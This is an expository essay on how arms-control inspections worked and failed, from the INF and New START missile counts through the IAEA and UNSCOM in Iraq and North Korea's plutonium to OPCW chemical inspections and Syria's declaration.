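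Votkinsk still produced the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Its first stage looked much like the SS-20's, so the monitors could not tell the missiles apart by glancing at the canister. They could stop any outgoing vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 stage, measure and weigh its load, and X-ray part of a missile canister. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened. They could also patrol the perimeter but had no right to enter the production buildings. An SS-20 could therefore have stayed hidden inside the factory, but it could not have reached the army without passing the monitors or crossing the perimeter.

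West Germany and several Soviet allies owned shorter-range missiles that the treaty's inspections did not cover, and they chose to destroy them between 1991 and 2002, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Some were SS-23s that the Soviet Union had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria but left off its list. The United States learned of these only in 1990, after East Germany disclosed that it had some. American inspectors could have checked every site on the Soviet list correctly without finding them.

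### Warheads under New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited weapons rather than banning them, so inspectors had to count what remained. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers. It could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, but the two sides tracked where these missiles were and used inspections to confirm that none had been deployed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

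Twice a year the two governments exchanged data on their forces, and in between they notified each other of changes, such as a missile's move to another base. Every missile and bomber had a unique serial number that inspectors could read on site and compare with the data, so a government that showed them the same missile at two bases risked being caught.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts covered its warheads and opened its front section. The covers hid the design but let the inspectors count the objects underneath. If the hosts said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to check that it was not nuclear.

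Ten counts a year are a small sample. Suppose a country has 300 deployed missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 30 of them. If inspectors choose ten missiles at random, they have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the 30. If the country overloads only three, the chance is about 10%. The inspections could deter large-scale cheating much better than cheating on a few missiles.

The treaty's warhead total also depended partly on its counting rules. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, and warheads in storage and shorter-range nuclear weapons did not count. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* puts the full stockpiles at roughly 4,300 Russian warheads and 3,700 American ones, citing the Federation of American Scientists.

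The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections before the coronavirus pandemic halted them in March 2020, and inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally but temporarily withdrew its sites from inspection, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to keep to the main limits but stopped sending the required data. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

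Without inspections, the American government became less sure of Russia's numbers. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Satellites could still photograph silos and submarines but could not count the warheads inside a missile.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the New START limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never gave a formal reply. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no binding limits on the US and Russian arsenals and no active negotiations, although Trump had called for a new treaty. According to RFE/RL's *New START*, a senior State Department official denied on 17 February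 that the two governments had informally agreed to keep to the old limits.

### Why the counts were reliable

The missile treaties covered large objects that each side could list, number and recognise. Inspectors did not have to judge whether a missile was well maintained or what its owner intended. Plutonium accounting has the same advantage when the material is in fuel assemblies, but loses much of it when the material is liquid or powder.

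Mutual inspection also helped. Each government both hosted and conducted inspections, so it had a reason to ask for rules it could tolerate at its own bases. It could also respond to obstruction by obstructing the other side's inspections. This threat discourages a government that wants inspections to continue, but has little effect on one that is ready to lose them. After 2022, American retaliation did not bring Russia back, and both sides ended up with less information.

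Satellites provided a second source of evidence that the inspected side did not control. The INF parties agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, and the treaty provided for opening the roofs of mobile missile shelters, as The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes. An image of an unlisted base could suggest that a declaration was incomplete, which a visit to listed bases could not do. The IAEA had no satellites of its own, and its routine inspections were limited to agreed points in declared plants, which is partly why Iraq could hide a weapons programme before 1991.

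### The dispute over the 9M729

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on 1 June 2001, after 13 years, but the ban remained in force. From at least 2013 the United States raised concerns that Russia was violating it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The dispute concerned a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials said Russia had tested it to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and to less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some longer tests from fixed launchers, but only for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. In the American account, Russia had used the two series of tests to develop a banned missile.

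Russia denied this and gave the maximum range as 480 km. It made accusations in return, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign military officers a launcher and what it said was the missile's canister. American officials stayed away, arguing that a display could not prove how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

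The old inspections would probably not have settled the dispute over the 9M729. The short-notice teams could visit only listed sites, and the American monitors had watched a ballistic missile factory. A different manufacturer made the 9M729. Inspectors could have counted the new missiles if they had known where to look, but the missile's range depended on details such as fuel capacity. The flight-test evidence came from intelligence that Washington published only in part. NATO's members endorsed the American finding in December 2018. Outsiders without access to the intelligence had to weigh that finding against Russia's denial, and no foreign inspector had examined the missile.

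## Hidden programmes in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa, 1991 to 2004

### Iraq's second stock of uranium

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These areas took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, a former inspector's account (Thorne, 1992). Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium.

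The routine inspections did the task they were designed for. When inspectors returned after the war, they soon located most of the declared material, although Iraq had moved the used reactor fuel to pits in farmland during the bombing. The IAEA later concluded that Iraq had diverted none of the fuel under safeguards. The weapons programme used other uranium. In July 1991 Iraq disclosed nearly 400 tonnes that it had never reported. Some of it came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of Iraq's own fertiliser industry.

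Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all this material, so leaving it out was a breach. But a state's accounts can still balance perfectly if it keeps a second stock out of both the accounts and its declared plants. The IAEA had the right to seek a special inspection elsewhere. It had never carried one out at an undeclared site and had only press speculation about where to look.

Even declared fuel was inspected only about every six months. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel for a bomb. The war interrupted the work, and the IAEA did not learn of it until 1995. Had the work continued, Iraq might have extracted the uranium before the next inspection.

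### The hunt for the enrichment equipment

In April 1991 the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up all material usable in nuclear weapons, its chemical and biological weapons, and ballistic missiles with a range over 150 km. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest and could also choose nuclear sites for inspection. Later resolutions demanded unconditional access to sites and records, and UNSCOM had its own surveillance flights. An oil embargo gave Iraq a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors or appear to do so.

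Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, denied that it had any material usable in nuclear weapons. At Tuwaitha in May, inspectors found buildings stripped of equipment, signs of burned records, and debris apparently scattered to hide earlier work. They also visited Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory. Its enormous electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets made no sense for such a factory.

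Reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. Other intelligence suggested that Iraq was using calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. The United States had used calutrons in its wartime bomb project, and veterans of that work studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

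Thorne describes the second inspection, in late June, as a chase. Iraq kept the team out of a military camp for three days, and by the time the inspectors got in, the equipment was gone. They then went to another camp without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts. The IAEA team concluded that Iraq had an undeclared enrichment programme, and on 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment.

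In September inspectors acting on intelligence entered two buildings in central Baghdad and seized documents about the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials refused to let them leave the car park with the papers, and the inspectors stayed there for several days in front of television cameras. They left with a progress report on an implosion bomb, and with payrolls and organisation charts that showed the size of the programme.

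Iraq mostly admitted only what inspectors could already prove. Even after July, it denied that its centre at Al Atheer was for developing bombs and gave a false location for its centrifuge work, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

### The growth media

For four years Iraq maintained that its biological weapons work had consisted of ten people doing basic research. Some investigators came close to accepting this. A 1994 report concluded that UNSCOM already knew all there was to know about the subject, according to the chronology CBW Events.

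That autumn UNSCOM reviewed its evidence and tried to account for the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired. Growth media are nutrients for growing bacteria. Hospitals use small quantities to test for infections, while a weapons plant needs tonnes. UNSCOM reported its results in April 1995 (United Nations, 1995). Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kg of growth media a year. In 1988 a state import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kg, enough to supply them for about 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five.

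Iraq called this a one-off mistake by the agency, which had been buying for the Health Ministry. UNSCOM could test that explanation. Growth media spoil soon after the package is opened, so hospitals normally buy them in packets of 1 kg or less. These had come in drums of 25 to 100 kg, and they did not include the types that hospitals use most. The ministry had also kept placing its own small orders, including two for media that the agency had bought by the tonne only months before.

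About 22 tonnes were still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed the media and all the paperwork after the war. By this account, Iraq had sent none to regions without riots and had not resupplied the hospitals from the large stock that remained. Iraq presented delivery records as evidence, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

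Other evidence also suggested a biological weapons programme. Iraq had bought a dryer that could turn bacterial slurry into particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a size suited to spreading disease through the air. It denied trying to order virulent strains of anthrax, but the potential supplier confirmed that it had. The design of Al Hakam, supposedly an animal-feed plant, included an animal house with the kind of air filters that laboratories use to contain infection.

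None of this was direct evidence of a weapon. UNSCOM concluded only that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials, and used some of them, to produce biological agents. It could not tell how much agent Iraq had made or where it was. The inference was still strong, because some of the evidence came from foreign suppliers, whose records Iraq could not alter, and because Iraq's explanations were specific enough for UNSCOM to disprove.

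On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. The admission apparently led the Security Council to put off any thought of lifting the embargo, according to Aita (1995), in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions*. UNSCOM's experts doubted the new account and suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to explain the missing 17 tonnes.

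### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the banned weapons programmes for much of their history. On 7 August 1995 he left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq withdrew the biological declaration it had submitted that month and gave UNSCOM a very different one. On 20 August an Iraqi general directed the inspectors to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. They found boxes in a locked chicken house containing more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear programme.

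The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) and the April report together show what inspectors already knew and what they learned afterwards.

| Subject | Position before the defection | New information afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | UNSCOM had inferred production; Iraq admitted it on 1 July | Iraq declared more agents, sites and production |
| Biological weapons | UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had filled weapons; Iraq denied it | Iraq declared 166 filled bombs and 25 filled missile warheads |
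| VX, a nerve agent | Iraq admitted laboratory-scale work up to 1988 | UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had produced it on an industrial scale and continued until 1990 |
| Missiles | Iraq claimed to have destroyed 89 in secret | The true figure was 83; Iraq had inflated it to hide its own production of engines |

In biology the defection mostly added detail to what inspectors had already concluded, but it made far more difference to the chemical and missile investigations. In June 1995 UNSCOM had reported that Iraq had done most of what the Security Council required in those two fields. In December, in another United Nations (1995) report, UNSCOM claimed that the news about VX confirmed what it had long believed. But in a later report, which the United Nations (1999) circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*, UNSCOM accepted that Iraq had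 substantially misled it for four years and that its own positive findings had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value.

Permanent monitoring had worked better on current activity. In 1995 UNSCOM's cameras showed staff at missile plants still running machines that UNSCOM had ordered them to stop using. UNSCOM also had sixteen cameras at Al Hakam, but they could not show what the plant had produced in 1990.

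Much of the new information came from Iraq's reaction to the defection, not from Kamel. UNSCOM and the IAEA did not interview him until 22 August, after Iraq had changed its story and handed over the documents. UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, a record of the conversation, gives some reason for caution about treating him as independent confirmation. When he said there had been "very few" biological missile warheads, the UNSCOM chairman, Rolf Ekeus, suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. He also denied that Iraq had flight-tested chemical warheads, although Iraq soon admitted to three such tests.

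Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons and missiles, though it had kept blueprints, moulds and two launchers. The papers from the farm were not enough for inspectors to tell whether he was right, because they came mostly from individual plants, not from the headquarters of the weapons industry or the Defence Ministry. UNSCOM believed that Iraq had handed over only selected categories of documents and kept the rest.

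### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country reported that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Nyongbyon nuclear centre. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process, and by July they had found inconsistencies.

Plutonium consists of several isotopes, in proportions that depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. The proportions in the product and the waste from one operation should therefore match, but those in North Korea's samples did not. The waste came from producing plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and producing the declared plutonium had left other waste that it had not shown the inspectors. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, compared the samples to two gloves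 from different pairs.

Chemists can also estimate the date of a separation. Reprocessing removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. After t years the ratio of the two is approximately

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so inspectors can estimate when plutonium was separated from spent fuel by measuring the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241. The ratio is about 5% one year after separation, 10% after two years and 16% after three. North Korea declared a single separation operation in 1990, which should have left plutonium of one age, but the IAEA's analyses suggested that there had been several operations.

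The analyses could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. A few kilograms would be easy to hide, since they take up no more space than a fist, but the waste would be much harder. Blix estimated 200 cubic metres of waste per kilogram of plutonium, so the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb would leave about 1,600 cubic metres.

American satellite pictures showed two places at Nyongbyon where the waste might be. In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials visit one of them, a building that the North Koreans said had a single storey. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, workers had covered an apparent waste store with earth and planted trees and shrubs on it.

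On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested special inspections of both sites. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. The second objection deserves some weight, because North Korea was still officially at war with the country that had supplied the pictures, and a hostile government could use tips to steer inspectors towards military secrets. But the IAEA had found the mismatch in its own samples before it relied on the pictures. It also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, as long as it could still take samples.

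North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council (*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). The board's decision did not get inspectors into the two sites.

Inspectors could also estimate the missing plutonium by measuring selected fuel rods from the reactor, which would let them reconstruct its history and check whether North Korea had secretly replaced fuel. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the rods without letting the IAEA set any aside, and Blix warned that the chance to reconstruct the history would be lost within days, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The unloading continued, and in October the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the plants but put off the question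 of past plutonium production. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### South Africa's production records

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, after secretly dismantling its nuclear weapons. It had to declare all its nuclear material, but did not have to reveal that it had once had weapons. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that this declaration was complete, which led to its *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations*.

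Inspections began that November. The stock included a large amount of weapons-grade uranium metal, which soon made inspectors suspect a weapons programme. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and then destroyed a small nuclear arsenal. It had seven simple gun-type devices, the last unfinished. The IAEA added weapons experts to its team and began to check the dismantlement as well as the material. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes the work and was written by three officials involved in the inspections.

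The government had destroyed the designs of the bombs, so inspectors could not compare each weapon with its paperwork. They could, however, reconstruct how much highly enriched uranium South Africa might have produced. An enrichment plant divides the uranium-235 it receives between its product and its waste:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in waste

The difficulty is the amount of waste. Suppose a plant has left 1,000 tonnes of it, and the operator records its uranium-235 content as 0.400% when the true figure is 0.395%. The waste then holds 50 kg less uranium-235 than recorded. The missing 50 kg would be in the product, and it is twice the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

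Inspectors needed the plant's history as well as measurements of the material to narrow this kind of uncertainty. Von Baeckmann and colleagues stress that the work required wide cooperation from the authorities, who gave access to closed plants and operating archives. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the IAEA had concluded by September 1993 that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration. It was still checking the low-enriched uranium.

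This did not prove that nothing was missing, because the archives were the government's own and the calculation had a margin of error. But a forger would have had to keep years of operating records consistent with one another and with the waste still on site. The government also had little to gain by keeping a few bombs, since it had given up the arsenal by choice and wanted normal relations with other countries. Its openness had limits, however, and nobody carried out a comparable international check on South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programmes.

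### Iraq and the problem of proving absence

Iraq, too, had destroyed weapons before inspectors could count them, but it did so secretly in the summer of 1991 and said it had kept no records. UNSCOM therefore had to count fragments, and by the time it withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, it could not establish what had happened to about 500 aerial bombs because too little of them remained. Iraq had also declared that it lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas. It argued that the gas must have decayed, but when UNSCOM tested a dozen similar shells from a former storage site, the contents were still at least 94% pure.

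Some of the gaps came from the starting figures. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If so, about 6,000 more bombs might have been left in 1991. But the number "unaccounted for" was the difference between two uncertain totals, and a mistake in either could make it include weapons that did not exist.

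That August Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or certify that it had none. UNSCOM replied that the Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, which controlled the essential information. This rule is sensible because otherwise a state could benefit from destroying its records, but it can leave a state that has disarmed with no way to prove it. The nuclear case was clearer. According to a later report on the Acronym Institute website, the IAEA believed that it had a coherent picture of Iraq's old nuclear programme and had dismantled it.

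The Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq in November 2002. Blix led UNSCOM's successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which could go anywhere without notice. In less than four months it carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, some of them on tips from foreign intelligence services. It found some empty chemical rocket warheads and a type of missile that flew farther than 150 km, and began supervising the missiles' destruction. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Blix told the Council that he could not conclude from the gaps in Iraq's accounts that the missing weapons existed, but could not rule it out.

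The American and British governments believed that Iraq was hiding the weapons. They had reasons for distrust, since Iraq had deceived inspectors for years and UNSCOM's earlier confidence had been wrong. But this belief also made it very hard for any inspection to change their minds. If p is the chance someone gives to hidden weapons before a search, and q is the chance that the search would find them if they were there, then after a search that finds nothing the chance should be

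p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

The figures below are only illustrations.

| Belief in hidden weapons before the search | Chance that a search would find them | Belief after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% |
| 90% | 20% | 88% |

Someone who is already nearly certain that Iraq has hidden weapons, and thinks it is very good at hiding them, will learn hardly anything from hundreds of inspections that find nothing. Blix wanted several more months, which might have raised the chance of finding weapons if Iraq had them, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

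After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned captured officials. Its first head, David Kay, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". The group's final report, in September 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found only small numbers of old chemical munitions. Kamel had been largely right that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Before the war, American officials had cited his defection as a reason to distrust inspections, while UNSCOM's note of his interview remained confidential until early 2003.

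### Did inspection depend on defeat, defectors and intelligence?

Sceptics of inspection can point out that Iraq admitted inspectors only because it had lost a war, and that the most important nuclear finds of 1991 followed intelligence tips. North Korea, which had not lost a war, refused inspectors access to the two sites that mattered most. South Africa opened its archives because it had already decided to disarm.

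This argument is largely right about access, but it explains less well how inspectors found things. The IAEA had the powers of the ceasefire when it first entered Tuwaitha in May 1991, but it could not tell what the wrecked buildings had been for. In the biological case, UNSCOM needed technical judgment to see what a purchase of growth media implied, and it had forced an admission before Kamel defected. Inspectors found the isotope mismatch in North Korea without a defeat or a defector. They needed samples, which North Korea had provided itself, probably without realising how much a laboratory could learn from them.

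Inspectors could detect a false declaration without much cooperation, but they had great trouble establishing the true total. In Iraq and North Korea the missing quantities remained uncertain for years, and only South Africa's government helped to reconstruct them. More force would not necessarily have solved this, because a state under threat may hand over documents, as Iraq did in August 1995, but inspectors can't be sure it has handed over everything.

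Inspection may also have changed what Iraq did. Kamel told Ekeus that the inspectors had been "very effective" and that Iraq had destroyed weapons after inspections began. He may have wanted to please his visitors, and sanctions and the fear of further attack also pushed Iraq to disarm, so it is hard to say how much of the disarmament was due to inspection.

Intelligence gave inspectors leads, but using it also carried risks. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The reports seemed to support Iraq's long-standing complaint that inspectors were spies, and they damaged UNSCOM's standing with other governments. Intelligence could also be wrong. As evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, the United States supplied documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger.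 The IAEA examined the documents in March 2003 and found that they were forgeries.

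## Negotiated access since 1997 in chemical plants, Syria and Iran

Few governments would accept the powers that the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq. Two other agreements rely on governments' consent instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens private factories to international inspectors. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements to help the agency find undeclared nuclear work. Iraq's hidden nuclear programme was the main reason for the protocol.

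### Routine inspections of chemical plants

Ordinary industry uses toxic chemicals in huge quantities, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, can't simply search for them. The convention therefore ranks the most worrying ones in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than a tonne of these in total. Companies tell their own government which scheduled chemicals they make or use above certain thresholds, and the government sends the OPCW a declaration every year. Companies also report plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons agents.

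The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Category | Example | Peaceful use | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Research into protection and treatment | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | 10 |
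| Other organic chemicals | Many | Solvents, fuels, medicines | 130 |

Inspectors give 48 hours' notice at a Schedule 2 plant and can stay for four days. At Schedule 3 plants and unscheduled ones, they give five days' notice and can stay for one day. They compare the plant's records with the declaration, and its equipment with the product it is supposed to make. If a dye factory has unusually strong air filters, for example, its managers have to explain why. The inspectors also look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

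A facility agreement settles in advance which areas and records the inspectors will see and how they will take samples. Schedule 1 facilities must have one, and Schedule 2 plants normally do. These agreements prevent arguments when inspectors arrive, but the company also learns from them where inspectors are likely to look.

Plant staff usually take the samples while inspectors watch. The inspectors' instrument separates the mixture and breaks each compound into fragments, and software compares the pattern of fragments with a library of known chemicals. In its "blinded" mode, the software reports only matches with chemicals relevant to the convention, so inspectors do not learn what else the sample contains. They may therefore miss a weapon that is not in the library. Novichok nerve agents were added to the convention's Schedule 1 only after one was used in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

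The convention also limits how often inspectors can come. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants together, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 200 such sites gets no more than 13 inspections a year, so the average site can expect one about every 15 years. In a country with 1,000 sites, the average gap is at least 50 years.

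### Managed access

The fullest rules on managed access are in the part of the convention's verification annex that covers inspections one state demands of another. The host may remove sensitive papers, log off computers, and cover equipment. It may restrict sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases it may admit only some inspectors to a particular area.

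It can also use random selective access, which lets inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter. Suppose a site has 40 buildings and the inspectors may enter 10. If one building contains illegal work and they choose at random, they have a 25% chance of entering it. If the work occupies three buildings, they have about a 59% chance of entering at least one. Inspectors can improve these odds by using what they already know about the site. The host can't tell in advance which buildings to clean up, but inspectors could still easily miss a small laboratory.

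A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in some other way. If a company covers a reactor vessel to protect its design, it might lift part of the cover or let inspectors test residue from the drain. At ZZZZ Best, Larry Gray gave up his right to call the building's owner and received no other evidence of a contract. Managed access improves on that, but the convention does not define how good the substitute evidence must be.

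Chemical companies helped design this system. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised negotiators during the 1980s and early 1990s, and some companies opened their plants for trial inspections. They wanted to protect trade secrets and to distance their business from chemical weapons. Later, American companies had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because it restricts trade with countries that do not join it.

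Governments also had secrets to protect. The United States proposed much freer inspection in 1984, then retreated as officials considered what foreign inspectors might see at American military sites. British officials held practice inspections at their own military sites to test shrouding and similar methods. The resulting rules are probably more workable than any that inspectors could have written alone, but those who expected to host inspections had a large say in the limits on them.

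Some countries weakened the rules further when they joined. American law forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country and lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. Confidentiality also depends on how well the inspectors protect their own computer systems. The OPCW reported in March 2026 that it had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous council session.

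### What destruction proved

Inspectors could be most certain about weapons they saw destroyed. They stayed at destruction plants while the plants were running and checked the declared munitions and chemicals going in. By July 2023 the eight countries that had declared stockpiles had destroyed all of them, more than 72,000 tonnes. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) describes this as fulfilling one of the convention's main goals.

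The total excludes weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, which the two countries are still digging up. The OPCW reported that Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items by the end of January 2026. The total also excludes anything that a government kept off its declaration. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of nearly 40,000 tonnes. The Salisbury poisoning happened less than six months later, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW's finding and Britain's could both be correct, because an undeclared nerve agent would not have gone through the destruction plants.

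### The inspection nobody has requested

Under the convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection at any location in the other country, declared or not. The OPCW's council can stop a request as frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The accused state can't refuse the inspection, though it can use managed access to limit what the team sees.

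The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them in within 108 hours. Until then, it must record vehicles leaving the site, and inspectors can check the exits once they get there. Four and a half days is long enough to burn papers and wash down a laboratory, but moving a large stockpile out unnoticed would be difficult.

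No state has ever requested such an inspection. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence, and the accused can retaliate with a request of its own. A government that is certain of its accusation may also expect the accused to hide the evidence in time and then use the inspectors' report to claim innocence.

The threat of the procedure may deter cheating even if nobody uses it, but each year of disuse probably makes a request look more hostile, which makes one less likely. The OPCW can't start the procedure itself. In March 2026, its director-general said of alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war that nobody had sent a sufficiently substantiated request and that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

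Governments have used less confrontational methods instead. Ukraine, for instance, invited OPCW experts to its territory three times, and they confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot control agent. A state doesn't need its enemy's consent for such a visit, but the experts can inspect only the place where the chemical was used, not the factory or depot it came from.

### The abandoned biological weapons protocol

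The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, random visits to declared facilities, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. American drug companies had pressed the point about trade secrets. Inspectors can test a chemical plant for a listed agent without learning much about its product, but a biotechnology company's product may be the organism itself, and a competitor who obtained a sample could grow it. A biological programme is also harder to recognise by its size than a chemical one, because a small culture can grow into a large one within days.

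The protocol's defenders replied that the host would decide how much access to give on routine visits, so a company could protect whatever it wanted. That answers much of the worry about secrets, but it strengthens the argument that the visits would have found little. UNSCOM's work in Iraq supports the defenders on a different point, since its inspectors inferred a biological programme without a sample of the weapon. But this took them four years, even with far stronger powers than the protocol would have given anyone.

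### Syria's declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed well over a thousand people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared 26 locations (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

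An international operation removed 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents from Syria, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals removed in 2014 were destroyed, as were all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. In July 2014 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said that the deal had got 100% of the chemical weapons out, but inspectors had verified only the declared ones.

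The OPCW already had doubts about Syria's declaration and set up a team in 2014 to examine it. Samples from a site where Syria had not reported any nerve agents soon showed traces of them. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times, often after inspectors had confronted it with a discrepancy, much as Iraq had done. Over the years the team listed 26 problems and resolved only seven. The remaining 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

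The attacks also continued. Sarin killed civilians in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and chlorine killed people in Douma a year later. An earlier attack, in October 2016, injured 35 people when a cylinder hit a cave system in Kafr Zeita. In January 2026 the OPCW reported that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder.

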